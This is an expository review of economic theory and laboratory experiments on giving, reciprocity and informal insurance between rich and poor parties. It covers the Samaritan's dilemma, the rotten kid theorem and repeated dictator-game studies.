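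They used this condition to distinguish enforced reciprocity from a desire to look generous. Someone who wants to impress a friend should give more whenever the friend will find out who gave, even if the experimenter halves the coins. Someone who expects repayment should do so only when giving is efficient. Their field experiments, described later, tested these predictions.

Being poor does not by itself ensure that someone meets the condition if they have to repay in coins. A coin is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, so returning it is also a greater loss. Suppose someone with 10 coins a month and logarithmic utility receives 5 coins this month and repays them next month. The gift adds about 0.41 units of utility and the repayment takes away about 0.69, so they would have been better off without the favour.

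Temporary need meets the condition. Someone who has 10 coins this month but will have 100 next month gains about 1.10 units from receiving 20 coins now and loses only 0.22 by repaying them next month. The condition also holds if the poor person can repay with a favour that is worth more to the rich person than the least the poor person would accept for doing it. If an afternoon of childcare is worth 20 coins to a rich neighbour and the poor person would do it for 5, they can accept a gift of 20 coins, look after the children in return and be 15 coins better off. This mechanism doesn't help someone who is permanently poor and can offer only coins.

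The size of the favour depends on how much the *receiver* would lose if the relationship ended. In the repeated ultimatum game, a poor responder had bargaining power because the rich proposer had a lot to lose. Here, a poor person who badly needs the relationship can obtain a larger favour because the giver can count on being repaid. The giver's altruism partly replaces this effect, so a friend who would have given something anyway adds less than V in expectation of repayment, since each further coin matters less to the giver once the receiver is better off.

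### The Samaritan's dilemma

A poor party that cannot return favours can still influence a donor who cares about its welfare. In a 1975 essay, James Buchanan described the Samaritan's dilemma, in which a person who expects help does less for themselves to receive more.

Suppose a donor with 100 coins gives g of them to a recipient who has saved s. The donor has logarithmic utility and puts a weight of 0.25 on the recipient's utility, so the donor chooses g to maximise

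ln(100 − g) + 0.25 × ln(s + g).

The donor's best gift is g = 20 − 0.8s, where s is what the recipient has saved. The donor gives 20 coins if the recipient has saved nothing and 12 if the recipient has saved 10. Those 10 coins leave the recipient only 2 coins better off, because the donor gives 8 fewer.

Suppose there is also an earlier round, in which the recipient has 40 coins to spend or save, and the recipient weighs the two rounds equally. Without a donor, the recipient would save 20 coins and spend 20 in each round. With a donor, the recipient spends all 40 coins in the earlier round, enters the later round with nothing and receives 20. Saving 20 coins would have reduced the gift to 4. The recipient has 20 coins to spend in the later round with or without a donor, so the gift's only effect is to let the recipient spend 20 more coins in the earlier round.

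The recipient has extracted 16 coins without any power to refuse, repay or punish. This is impossible in a one-shot game, because the recipient has no earlier round in which to become poorer. The strategy suits only fairly poor recipients, since someone with more than 80 coins in the first round would do better to save half of them and go without the gift.

*Samaritan versus rotten kid* (Dijkstra, 2007) analyses a version in which the recipient chooses how hard to work. If the recipient moves first, they work less than the donor would like, because the donor gives more when they earn less. If the donor moves first, the recipient can no longer affect the gift and so has no reason to work less.

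Altruism can also have the opposite effect on a selfish recipient. Gary Becker's rotten kid theorem concerns a child whose actions affect a parent's income. Suppose the parent has 95 coins and the child 5, and the parent has the same preferences as the donor above. The parent will give the child enough to bring it up to a fifth of the family's 100 coins, which is 20. Even a selfish child will give up its 5 coins if that earns the parent another 10, because the family then has 105 coins and the child ends up with 21. Dijkstra shows that the theorem holds only if the child cannot change how much it costs the parent to make the child better off. The parent must also move last, whereas the donor in the Samaritan's dilemma wants to move first.

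In *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma*, Bruce and Waldman (1990) extended Becker's model from one period to two and found that both effects can occur in the same family. A child who would never reduce the family's income within a period may still spend too much early on to receive more later. In *Altruism and Time Consistency*, Lindbeck and Weibull (1988) studied a similar problem between people who care about each other, and between a social bureau and its client. In their model, the same two people might settle into an equilibrium where the recipient saves and needs no help, or into one where the recipient saves little because they expect help.

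### What the donor can do about it

In the example, the donor pays 20 coins and the recipient spends 40 in the first round and 20 in the second. Both would be better off if the donor could promise 17 coins in the second round regardless of what the recipient saved. The recipient would then save 11.5 coins and spend 28.5 in each round, which would make them slightly happier, and the donor would pay 3 coins less.

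But the donor will later want to break the promise. Once the recipient has saved 11.5 coins, the donor would rather give about 11 than 17. If the recipient has saved nothing, the donor would rather give 20. A recipient who knows this has no reason to save.

Paying the 17 coins in cash at the start makes things worse. The recipient, who now has 57 coins, can spend them all and come back with nothing. The donor, who has 83 left, will then give almost 17 more.

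Help in kind can solve the problem, as Bruce and Waldman argued in *Transfers in Kind* (1991). Suppose the donor puts 17 coins into a deposit that the recipient cannot touch until the second round, or pays for training that will be worth as much by then. A recipient who spends everything in the first round will then get only 3 more coins from the donor in the second. The recipient is better off saving 11.5 coins and having 28.5 in each round, even though the donor has promised nothing about further help.

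Lindbeck and Weibull suggested compulsory social security, which prevents people from reaching old age with nothing. If a law made the recipient in the example save 20 coins, the donor would give 4 instead of 20. Such a law would protect the donor at the recipient's expense, whereas the locked deposit leaves both better off.

Sescon, in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, argues that the dilemma arises only when help replaces the recipient's own effort. For example, a food parcel reduces the need to grow food, whereas fertiliser is useful only to someone who has planted something.

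Buchanan called his own answer strategic courage. A donor who refuses to help now may teach the recipient to save in future, just as the chain store in the earlier example hoped to deter competitors by fighting the first few. Refusing is difficult for a donor who cares about the recipient. The donor in the example could never refuse, because under logarithmic utility, leaving the recipient with nothing is infinitely bad.

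All these examples assume that the donor responds strongly to the recipient's savings. Real donors seem to respond less. In one laboratory test, experimenters moved $3 from the dictator to the recipient before the dictator chose a gift. Dictators who cared only about the final division, and who would otherwise have given at least $3, should have cut their gifts by the full $3. The average gift fell by only 86 cents, or 29% of the amount moved. If the donor in the example cut the gift by 0.29 coins for each coin saved, instead of 0.8, the recipient would save about 6 coins instead of none. However, recipients in the test had no chance to make themselves poorer, and a dictator who saw one do it on purpose might give less.

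### Altruists who cannot threaten

Altruism also affects the insurance arrangements described earlier. Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruists find agreements hard to enforce because they are reluctant to punish people who break them.

In the earlier example, the rich party has a fixed income of 120 coins and the poor one has 20. If the rich party also puts the donor's weight of 0.25 on the poor party's utility, it will still give 48 coins whenever it wins after their agreement breaks down, because it does not want the poor party to have less than 68. The poor party therefore has much less to lose from a breakdown. At a δ of 0.9, it would accept a steady 75 coins from a selfish partner, but it will insist on about 130 from this one.

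The rich party is also willing to give more, so the most the poor party can get rises from 134 coins to about 169. Every constant income in this range is above the poor party's own average of 120, so the rich party is always the net giver. But the weaker threat also means that the two need a slightly higher δ to sustain constant incomes, nearly 0.64 compared with 0.62 when both were selfish.

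## Laboratory experiments in which a powerless recipient faces repeated decisions

Dictators usually give less when they decide again and the recipient still has no power. However, most of these experiments use stranger matching, so they do not show how dictators treat one person over time.

### Bringing dictators back to the laboratory

In *The Dynamics of Dictator Behavior*, Sass, Timme and Weimann (2015) report an experiment at the University of Magdeburg in which 377 students played the standard dictator game two or four times, on separate visits. On each visit, the dictator sat alone in a soundproof booth with ten €1 coins and put any number of them into an envelope for someone in another room. The dictators knew that the recipient was a different person every time and earned nothing except the gift.

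In half of the treatments, dictators signed a receipt for the money they took home, so the experimenter could see how much each had given. The other half were double-blind, so nobody, including the experimenter, could link a gift to a person. Each dictator in the double-blind treatments put a slip naming a city into the envelope and used the same city on every visit, which let the researchers follow individual dictators without knowing who they were.

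Of the 377 dictators, 239 played twice. Their average gift fell in all six groups, by 8% to 24%, and the fall was statistically significant in five. The other 138 dictators played four times, either at weekly intervals or with gaps of two hours, two days and two weeks. Their average gifts, in euros out of 10, were as follows.

| Treatment in Sass and colleagues | Dictators | 1st visit | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Change |
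|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly, signed receipt | 25 | 2.80 | 2.28 | 2.12 | 1.68 | −40% |
| Weekly, double-blind | 44 | 2.84 | 2.25 | 2.16 | 2.07 | −27% |
| Varying gaps, signed receipt | 32 | 3.28 | 2.84 | 2.53 | 2.31 | −30% |
| Varying gaps, double-blind | 37 | 2.49 | 1.89 | 1.68 | 1.43 | −43% |

These 138 dictators gave about 28% of the money on the first visit and averaged about 23% over all four. More than half of the total fall came at the second visit. In the weekly double-blind group, the later changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

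Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann (2017), in *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games*, found a much steeper fall at the same university. They recruited 40 dictators for three waves of double-blind sessions, four weeks apart, and analysed the 35 who attended every session. In each wave, the dictators played eight dictator games and two prisoner's dilemmas. They faced a different recipient in every game, the researchers recruited new recipients for every session, and nobody learned anyone else's choices.

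In four of the dictator games, each player started with 500 cents of laboratory money, worth about €3.33, and the dictator could take some or all of the recipient's. For every 50 cents taken, the dictator received between 25 and 100 cents, depending on the game. On average, dictators left the recipient 198 cents in the first wave, 75 in the second and 4 in the third. In the first wave, they tended to take less when the recipient lost more than the dictator gained, but by the third wave this made no significant difference.

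In the other four games, dictators could only add to the recipient's 500 cents, which would make the recipient richer than the dictator. They gave about 9 cents in the first wave and 6 in each later wave. Giving was stable only because it started too low to fall much.

The prisoner's dilemmas showed a similar drift. The dictators moved second and decided how they would respond to each possible choice by the other player. Between 20% and 29% of them, depending on the situation, started with the cooperative response and ended with the selfish one. Only 3% to 9% changed in the opposite direction.

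Generosity may have collapsed almost completely in the taking games partly because these dictators made so many decisions. They had played 20 games by the start of the third wave, whereas the dictators in the other Magdeburg experiment made only one decision per visit. An option to take money also reduces generosity even in one-shot games. The result is therefore good evidence of the direction of change, but not of how far giving would fall in a standard dictator game. In a master's thesis, de Jong repeated part of the experiment and again found that selfish choices became more common.

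### Repeating the game within one session

According to Brosig-Koch and colleagues, Engel's meta-analysis also found that dictators give less when they play repeatedly and are less likely to split the money equally. But that estimate comes from comparing experiments that differ in more than the number of rounds, and Engel did not control for every difference in procedure that affects giving. Following the same dictators over time avoids this problem.

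Experiments that follow dictators within a single session have produced mixed results. Achtziger, Alós-Ferrer and Wagner (2015) had participants play 12 dictator games after a task designed to affect their self-control, and found that gifts fell over the session. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) also used 12 games, as a baseline for a study of delegation, and seem to have found a decline. About a year later they ran a similar baseline with new participants, and average gifts did not fall, but they started at almost the level where the first group's had finished and so had less room to fall.

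Brañas-Garza, Bucheli and colleagues (2013) found no overall trend in giving across 16 games played in one session. What the players knew about each other varied between games but did not affect giving. This is the clearest case of stable average giving among these experiments, because the stability does not depend on dictators starting near zero. Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok (2012) found similar stability in a public-good game, where players affect each other's earnings by deciding how much to pay into a common pot. Participants came back several times to play, and average cooperation stayed about the same.

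### Why giving falls

One explanation for the decline in giving is that dictators learn about the recipients. Brañas-Garza, Kovářík and Neyse (2013) had 129 economics students play in a classroom at the start of their first year and again seven months later. The students gave much less the second time, which the researchers attributed to learning. By then the students knew each other, and might have formed a lower opinion of their classmates or a better idea of who needed money. In both Magdeburg experiments, the recipients were always new, so dictators could not learn about them in this way, yet giving still fell.

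Dictators may instead learn that nobody will reward or punish them. A student who is given €10 in a laboratory and told they may share it could reasonably conclude that the experimenter wants them to share some. Economists call this an experimenter demand effect. If dictators give partly for this reason, they should give less once they see that nothing happens to people who keep the money.

Sass and colleagues provide some evidence against a simple version of this explanation. In the groups with varying gaps, dictators who signed a receipt gave €0.79 more than double-blind dictators on the first visit and €0.88 more on the fourth, so the effect of being observed did not wear off. The weekly groups, though, showed almost no such difference to begin with. Double-blind dictators might also feel pressure simply from being in an experiment about sharing, and that pressure could fade.

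A third possibility is that people who have given feel entitled to be more selfish next time. Psychologists call this moral licensing, and they call the opposite effect, giving more after behaving selfishly, moral cleansing. Across their 16 games, Brañas-Garza, Bucheli and colleagues found that dictators tended to give less after a generous decision and more after a selfish one. This balancing makes individual gifts go up and down, but it need not lower the average.

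Balancing cannot fully explain a steady decline, because a dictator who feels entitled to keep more on the second visit should feel some pressure to give more on the third. Brosig-Koch and colleagues saw no systematic pattern of this kind. They suspect that licensing and fading experimenter pressure both helped cause the decline, but their experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

Sass and colleagues favour licensing, partly because the length of the gap between visits made no difference. They argue that having given before matters, however long ago it was. But dictators who had learned that nobody punishes selfishness would presumably still remember this after two weeks, so the finding does not favour one explanation over the other.

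They also asked 100 other students to judge sequences of gifts, paying them for matching the majority's opinion of how desirable each sequence was. Of the 50 who judged two-visit sequences, 70% rated a gift of €5 followed by €2 as "somewhat desirable", while 66% rated €2 on both visits as "somewhat undesirable". Giving less the second time seems acceptable after a generous start. How the total was divided also mattered. Among the students who judged four-visit sequences, gifts of €5, €2, €1 and nothing were much less popular than four gifts of €2, although both add up to €8.

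Giving could also decline over repeated games if a dictator plans a total and gives most of it early. Bolton and colleagues found that dictators gave about as much in total in ten $1 games as in one $10 game. They had expected dictators to give less in the ten games, because 30 cents would make little difference to any one recipient and spreading a gift over ten people would therefore seem less worthwhile.

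The Magdeburg results rule out one version of this explanation, in which dictators decide to give away the same total regardless of how many times they play. The double-blind dictators could tell how many visits to expect from the number of paper slips they received. Those who played twice gave about €4.50 in total, and those who played four times gave about €8.50. They could still have planned to give a fixed proportion, since these totals are about 22% and 21% of the money available.

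Totals cannot be the whole explanation, because Hamman and colleagues paid for only one randomly chosen round, which should make totals irrelevant, and still saw a decline in their first experiment.

Separating licensing from fading pressure requires a different test. An experimenter could randomly assign dictators to a first round in which giving is either cheap or expensive, so that one group gives more. Everyone would then play the same standard game in the second round. If licensing matters, the group that gave more at first should now give less than the other, but if only experience of the laboratory matters, the two groups should give the same amount. The experimenter could also recruit people who have taken part in many experiments but never in one about sharing. If they give less than newcomers in their first dictator game, licensing from earlier gifts cannot be the reason.

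### Whether a good record earns a larger gift

A powerless recipient's earlier behaviour may affect what the dictator gives. Servátka (2007), in *Does Generosity Generate Generosity?*, tested this at the University of Arizona by telling dictators how their recipient had behaved as a dictator towards someone else. Recipients had made that earlier choice without knowing that anyone would see it, so they were not trying to build a reputation. No two people played together more than once.

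In the first experiment, both players had $10, and the dictator could take up to $5 from the recipient or give the recipient any amount up to $10, which the experimenter tripled. The 26 dictators in the analysis took an average of $3.88 from strangers and $3.50 from people whose record they knew, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most took the full $5 in both cases. Only two recipients had a record of giving, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether dictators treat generous recipients better. Those two received gifts of $3 and $5.

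The second experiment removed the option to take. The dictator had $10, the recipient had nothing, and the experimenter again tripled any gift. Each of the 68 dictators made one decision. The 34 who knew nothing about the recipient gave $1.71 on average, while the 34 who knew the recipient's record gave $3.03.

Most of the increase went to recipients who had been reasonably generous. The 20 who had given $2 or more received an average of $3.70, before tripling. The 14 who had given $1 or nothing received an average of $2.07, still slightly more than strangers received. Two dictators gave their entire $10 to recipients in the more generous group, but without these two gifts that group's average would still have been $3.00.

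A record of generosity was profitable only because the experimenter tripled the gifts. The more generous recipients had given about $2.05 more than the others when they were dictators, and later dictators gave up about $1.63 more for them. Tripling turned that $1.63 into $4.89. Without tripling, the generous recipients would have lost about 42 cents by being generous. A poor person with nothing to give could not have built such a record.

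The recipient's record might affect giving because dictators want to reward generosity, but also because it shows them what other people consider normal and makes the recipient less anonymous. In *Separating Reputation, Social Influence, and Identification Effects in a Dictator Game* (2007), Servátka therefore compared these results with those of two further groups. Dictators who learned only the day of the month on which the recipient was born gave $2.03 on average. Those who learned what someone other than the recipient had given gave $2.71, close to the $3.03 that dictators gave when they knew the recipient's own record.

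The difference between $2.71 and $3.03 is not statistically significant. But four dictators who learned about someone else gave all $10, which pulled up that group's average. The median gift was $1.50 in that group and $3 among dictators who knew the recipient's record, and the difference between the groups was weakly significant in tests that give less weight to extreme gifts. Dictators also tended to give more to recipients with better records, but did not give significantly more when they learned that someone else had been generous. This suggests that some dictators reward generosity, but with about 34 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain.

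People who know that others will see their record have a reason to improve it. Servátka's dissertation, *Experiments on fairness and reputation* (2006), reports that dictators gave more when they knew that their choices, but not their identities, would later become known.

### What changes when the recipient stays the same

Brosig-Koch and colleagues review several earlier repeated dictator experiments and do not describe any as keeping the same dictator and recipient together. This makes it hard to apply the results to a poor person who depends on one rich giver. The dictator in the earlier example, who wants a recipient to go home with 30 coins, would give 30 to each new recipient but only 30 in total to a recipient who stayed for every round. Experiments with new recipients would therefore overstate what a recipient who stayed could expect from this dictator.

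These experiments could also understate how much repetition helps the recipient. A dictator may come to care about someone they deal with every week, or find it harder to refuse someone who received nothing last time. Moral licensing may make it easier to refuse one stranger after giving to another, but a person who has helped someone once may feel responsible for helping them again.

An experimenter could measure these effects by randomly assigning some dictators to the same recipient for ten rounds and others to a new recipient each round. The experimenter would tell dictators which to expect and pay for every round. Practice and fading pressure from the experimenter should affect both groups, so a difference in average gifts would show the effect of dealing with the same person. If fixed recipients received 25 coins a round and changing recipients received 20, keeping the same recipient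 would have added 5 coins a round, even if gifts in both groups had fallen over time.

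## Laboratory experiments in which giver and receiver may change places

If the player who receives money in one round may be the one who has it in a later round, even a selfish player can have a reason to give. In the laboratory, people give more when they expect the relationship to last. The poorer player gains from this on average, but only by a few coins a round.

### Sharing a prize that either player may win

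Charness and Genicot tested the theory of informal insurance in an experiment with 94 participants at UCLA. As in the earlier examples, two players received fixed incomes in each round, and one of them, chosen at random, received another 200 coins. Each could send coins to the other. They could not talk, and the instructions never mentioned insurance or sharing risk. In three sessions, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another with the same partner. In the other three, the chance was 90%. When a match ended, everyone got a new partner.

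At the end, the experimenters drew one round at random and paid only for that round, at $1 for 17 coins. If every round had counted, good and bad luck would mostly have cancelled out over the session. With only one paid round, a player with 20 coins could earn about $1 from the game while a partner with 320 earned nearly $19.

Lucky players gave 23.7 coins on average when δ was 0.8 and 49.5 when it was 0.9. Average gifts were higher in each of the three sessions with a δ of 0.9 than in any of the other three. Still, the players fell well short of sharing fully. When both had a fixed income of 70, the lucky player would have had to give 100 coins to leave them equal, but gave only 55 on average at a δ of 0.9. Even then, about a quarter of lucky players gave nothing.

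An altruist who thinks only about the current round has no reason to give more when the match is likely to last longer, so the effect of δ suggests that people gave partly to keep the arrangement going. Two other results also support this interpretation. Participants who had taken fewer risks in an earlier investment task gave more, as the insurance model predicts, and participants who received less than they had expected gave less afterwards.

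Unlucky players also sent coins, but only about 6 a round when δ was 0.8 and 12 when it was 0.9. These small gifts may have worked as a signal. When players won, they gave about 4.5 more coins for every 10 that an unlucky partner had sent in the first round. First-round gifts from lucky partners had a weaker effect per coin. A poor player might therefore encourage a rich one to share by giving a little first, although people who gave early may also have behaved differently from others later.

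### How much the poorer player gained

The matches alternated between pairs with equal fixed incomes and pairs in which one player had 120 coins and the other 20. In the unequal pairs, the rich player gave more after winning than the poor player did. Because each won half of the rounds on average, the average net transfer to the poor player per round was half the difference between their average gifts.

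| Unequal pairs in Charness and Genicot, in coins | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rich player's average gift after winning | 25.8 | 54.6 |
| Poor player's average gift after winning | 16.3 | 32.1 |
| Net flow to the poor player per round | 4.7 | 11.3 |

The flow more than doubled, to 11.3 coins, when the relationship was likely to last longer, but this was still less than 6% of the prize. These figures count only what winners gave. Rich players also tended to give more than poor ones after losing, so the true flow was somewhat larger.

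In the insurance model, this flow has a ceiling because a selfish rich player would leave rather than pay too much. With logarithmic utility, the ceiling is about 8 coins a round at a δ of 0.8 and 15 at 0.9. The ceiling of 15 is slightly above the 14 coins in the earlier example, which required both players to have constant incomes. The actual flows were therefore about 60% of the ceiling at a δ of 0.8 and 75% at 0.9.

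Paying for only one round complicates the comparison. A longer match adds rounds to the session, so each round is less likely to be the one paid. Charness and Genicot calculate that players should therefore give the next round a weight of about 0.72 when the continuation probability is 0.8, and about 0.87 when it is 0.9. Those weights lower the ceilings to about 4 and 13 coins, so the rich players were paying roughly as much as selfish players would if the poor players had all the bargaining power.

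The ceilings also depend on how risk-averse the players were. In the investment task, participants could put up to 100 units into a gamble that had an even chance of paying back 2.5 times the stake or nothing. If participants considered only this gamble, the typical choice in the more cautious group implies so little risk aversion that a selfish rich player would give at most about 1 coin a round, even at a δ of 0.9. If they also considered the roughly $17 they could expect to earn in the session, their choices fit logarithmic utility fairly well. The observed flow could therefore come from self-interest alone, but it could also include some altruism.

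Gifts also varied widely between people. Charness and Genicot divided participants into more and less cautious groups and reported the median gift in each. In two of the four combinations of caution and δ, the poor player's median gift was larger than the rich player's. In the less cautious group at a δ of 0.9, for example, poor winners gave a median of 24 coins and rich winners gave 8. Part of the average net transfer to the poor therefore came from a minority of very generous rich players, and a poor player with a typical partner might gain nothing.

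The experiment did not include pairs who played only once, so it shows the effect of a longer relationship but not the full effect of repeated play compared with a single game. At a δ of 0.9, rich winners gave about 27% of the prize. Dictators in Engel's meta-analysis gave a similar share to people who could never repay them. The two situations differ in many ways, but the similarity is a reason not to attribute the whole gift to repetition.

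### Why unequal pairs shared less

The insurance model predicts more sharing in unequal pairs because the poorer player will pay more for insurance. For the more cautious participants at a δ of 0.8, it predicts gifts of 37 coins from poor winners and 32 from rich ones. Instead, averaged over both values of δ, inequality reduced the average gift from 47.5 coins to 34.2. Of the 94 participants, 60 gave more on average in equal pairs and 32 in unequal ones.

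Most of the drop came from the poor players. After winning, they gave an average of 25.6 coins, compared with 42.9 for the rich players and 47.5 for players in equal pairs. The poor players refused to pay extra for insurance, which is partly why they received more than they gave overall.

Whether rich or poor winners were more generous depends on the standard. A rich winner had 320 coins to the partner's 20 and needed to give 150 to equalise their holdings, while a poor winner had 220 to the partner's 120 and needed to give only 50. At a δ of 0.9, rich winners gave about 36% of the equalising amount and poor winners about 64%. A poor player could reply that the rich one would still have the higher income in the next round. Charness and Genicot suggest that each side may judge its own wealth in the way that suits it, and that people may also identify more easily with someone in the same position.

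An experiment in northern Ghana shows that a partner's wealth can discourage people from sharing even when it doesn't affect the terms. Gallenstein (2022), in *Inequality and risk management*, gave 158 people from rural communities either 4 or 8 cedis to invest in a project. The project had a 70% chance of tripling the money and otherwise lost it all. Each participant had an anonymous partner and could accept or reject a fixed agreement on what the two would pay each other if only one of their projects succeeded.

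For example, an agreement might require whichever partner succeeded to pay 4 cedis, which was a third of the winnings for someone who had invested 4 cedis but only a sixth for a partner who had invested 8. People with the smaller investment accepted the same offers 8.9 percentage points less often when their partner was wealthier. Gallenstein's explanation is that they considered it unfair for a wealthier person to pay no more than they did.

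Rejecting such agreements could cost participants money. In some rounds, they could also buy full insurance, which gave the poorer ones a guaranteed 6 cedis instead of a gamble worth 8.4 on average. The poorer participants chose it 11.1 percentage points more often when their partner was wealthier. Nobody in this experiment was building a relationship, so concern for fairness could also have reduced what the poor players gave at UCLA, regardless of what they expected their partners to do later.

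### When cooperation pays one side more

Other evidence suggests that people will tolerate an unequal arrangement if it gives them enough. In *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality*, Bland, Bochet and colleagues (2023) had 770 students in the United States and Spain play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. If neither player cooperated, each received 3 points. If only one cooperated, that player received nothing and the other received 10. If both cooperated, then depending on the treatment, each received 9, each received 6, or one received 9 and the other 6.

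Pairs stayed together until a die roll ended the match, and each participant then got a new partner. When δ was 0.8, players cooperated in the first round of a match at the following rates.

| Reward when both cooperate | Cooperation in the first round |
|---|---|
| 9 points each | 70% |
| 9 and 6, with players swapping positions every round | 50% |
| 6 points each | 34% |
| 9 and 6, with fixed positions | 32% |

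Cooperation rates were almost the same when the rewards were 9 and 6 as when both players received 6, which suggests that people did not dislike the inequality itself. Cooperation seems to have depended instead on how much the player with the smaller reward could gain by betraying a cooperative partner. That player could earn 4 extra points but would lose 3 points in every later round if the cooperation collapsed. The player with the larger reward could gain only 1 point and would then lose 6 a round.

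Bland and colleagues estimate that 54% of the lower earners and 43% of the higher earners in the unequal game always refused to cooperate, compared with 12% of players when both could earn 9. The higher earners presumably expected to be betrayed. They would have benefited from paying their partners to cooperate, but the rules did not allow this. Swapping positions had much the same effect as a payment of 1.5 points from the higher earner to the lower one, because each then averaged about 7.5 points when both cooperated. Swapping raised cooperation from 32% to 50%.

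These results seem to conflict with those from UCLA, where inequality did reduce sharing. One possible reason is that players in the prisoner's dilemma could only cooperate or refuse, so they had no amount to agree on. The winners at UCLA had to decide how much each side ought to give, which is harder to agree on when incomes are unequal.

### Rich players who choose their partners

A poor person may also have to attract a rich partner first. Chen and Igarashi (2023) recruited 232 people online in Japan, 216 of whom remained in the analysis, and told them all that they were rich residents of an imaginary city. In each of 20 rounds, participants chose a rich or a poor partner and decided how much of their 600 points to put into a joint account. The account grew by half, and the two partners split it equally.

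The partners were computer programs. Poor ones had about 300 points and contributed 75–95% of them, while rich ones had about 600 and contributed 25–45%. In the last ten rounds, participants could also give their partner 50 points before deciding on their main contribution. Those who chose a poor partner and gave the 50 points then contributed an average of 56% of what they had left, the highest of any combination of these choices.

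In such a round, a typical poor partner would have gone from 300 points to about 507, and the participant from 600 to about 696. The poor partner would therefore have received about two thirds of the joint gain. This was possible only because the account multiplied both players' contributions and the poor partner contributed nearly everything.

Chen and Igarashi conclude that small favours encourage the giver to cooperate across the divide between rich and poor. Their design offers only weak support for this. Participants could give a favour only in the second half, after they had had ten rounds to discover that poor partners were more cooperative. People who already planned to contribute a lot may have been more willing to give a favour. And because every poor partner was generous and every rich one was selfish, the experiment does not show how participants would have treated an ordinary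 poor person.

### Rewarding a past favour or buying a future one

People may return favours out of gratitude or because they want more favours later. Economists call the first motive intrinsic reciprocity and the second, which underlies enforced reciprocity, instrumental reciprocity. The difference matters to a poor person near the end of a relationship, when only gratitude or altruism can still lead a rich person to give.

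*Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2011) separated the two motives in an experiment with 132 students at New York University. In each round, a computer proposed a payoff for each of two players. One payoff could be negative, but the sum never was. Both players had to approve the proposal, or neither received anything. A player who approved a loss was therefore doing the other a favour, and might hope for one in return in a later round.

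Each game lasted at least six rounds and then had an 80% chance of continuing after each further round. Some participants kept the same partner for all ten games, while others got a new one for each game. The experimenters told some participants when they had reached the last round of a game.

Players with changing partners who received this warning accepted about 19% of losses in earlier rounds but 11% in the last one. A player motivated by gratitude would have had no reason to accept fewer losses. The warning had no such effect on players who kept the same partner for all ten games, presumably because they would meet that partner again in the next game. These players were also more generous overall, accepting losses of up to about 19 points on average, compared with 10 to 13 for players whose partners changed.

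Cabral and colleagues classified 74.2% of the participants as strictly selfish because their decisions depended only on their own payoff in the proposal. A partner's kindness earlier in the game rarely made a significant difference. But people still accepted 11% of losses when they knew the game was over, more than half the earlier rate, so the hope of future returns cannot explain every favour. Gratitude may also take longer to affect decisions, since among players with fixed partners, those whose partner had been kinder in the first five games tended to accept larger losses in the last five.

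### A reputation with third parties

A giver can also be rewarded by someone other than the recipient. A shopkeeper who helps a poor customer may attract other customers who hear about it. Engelmann and Fischbacher, in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, tested this with 80 students in Zurich. In each of 80 rounds, the computer formed new pairs and made one member of each pair the donor, who could pay 6 points to give the recipient 15.

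Each participant's record was public for half of the experiment and private for the other half. If a recipient's record was public, the donor could see how often that person had helped in their last five chances. A donor whose own record was private therefore had nothing to gain from helping.

| How often donors helped | Donor's record public | Donor's record private |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's record public | 74% | 37% |
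| Recipient's record private | 69% | 32% |

Donors helped about twice as often when others would know about it. Recipients gained far more from the donor's wish for a good reputation than from having a public record of their own. A powerless recipient can therefore receive more because third parties are watching the giver. This can happen even if the two have no relationship, as long as the giver will later need help from people who know what happened.

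Even donors whose own records were private helped more often when the recipient had a better record, so some people rewarded generosity without expecting anything back. Participants did best by helping in four of every five chances, which earned them an average of 2.4 points a round after the cost of helping. A record of five refusals earned nothing, although almost all the observations of that record came from one participant.

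Everyone in this experiment could afford to help. A poor person who cannot might end up with the same record as someone who refuses, unless others can see the reason. Participants whose records were private received help almost as often as those whose records were public, so having no reputation was much better than being known for never helping.

Calculating participants also earned more than kind ones. A quarter of the participants helped only while their own record was public. Those who responded strongly to having a public record but took little account of the recipient's record earned 23% more than the average in their session, while those who rewarded good records but hardly cared about their own earned 31% less than average. Engelmann and Fischbacher point out that if people copied whoever earned most, the calculating type would spread and eventually undermine the system.

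### When changing roles made dictators keep more

One experiment seems to contradict the idea that changing places encourages sharing. Classen (2005), in *Role Switching in Multiple Round Dictator Game Experiments*, analysed dictator games over 100 tokens at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. In one session, 24 students played 46 rounds, and the computer chose who would be dictator each time. In two other sessions, 24 students played 12 rounds each and kept the same role.

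Instead of dividing the 100 tokens, the dictator could take a smaller fixed amount, such as 46 or 82 tokens, and leave the recipient with nothing. Dictators almost always declined, and the size of the amount had no consistent effect on how they then divided the 100 tokens.

Dictators who changed roles kept 95% of the tokens on average and took all of them 65% of the time. In the two sessions with fixed roles, dictators kept 87% and 80%. Recipients therefore received about 5 tokens a round when roles changed, and about 13 and 20 when roles were fixed.

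The main difference from the UCLA experiment is that the players could not repay each other in a lasting relationship. Each pair met exactly twice, once in each role, and the players were anonymous, so a dictator who gave 40 tokens could not expect the recipient to recognise the giver and return the favour. The experiment is therefore best compared with games between strangers, where self-interested dictators should give nothing.

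The students also had little need for insurance. Everyone was dictator 23 times, and the experimenters paid for every round at 1.5 cents a token. If all dictators kept everything, each student would earn $34.50, the same as if they all split every sum equally. Actual earnings ranged from $28.61 to $36.72, so selfish divisions led to fairly equal totals. In the sessions with fixed roles, a recipient's earnings from the game depended entirely on gifts, which gave a fair-minded dictator much more reason to share.

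Changing roles also let players see how others behaved. Dictators were more likely to raise their demand if their last one was smaller than the amount another dictator had most recently taken from them. Classen shows how a few selfish players can set off a chain reaction. Someone who would like to split the money equally receives nothing from a selfish dictator, makes up for it by keeping everything in the next turn, and so gives another player a reason to do the same.

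The larger number of rounds could explain part of the gap, since dictators often give less with practice, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Dictators who changed roles were already keeping more than 95% after the first ten rounds, when each had made only about five decisions. Those with fixed roles made 12 decisions and still kept less on average.

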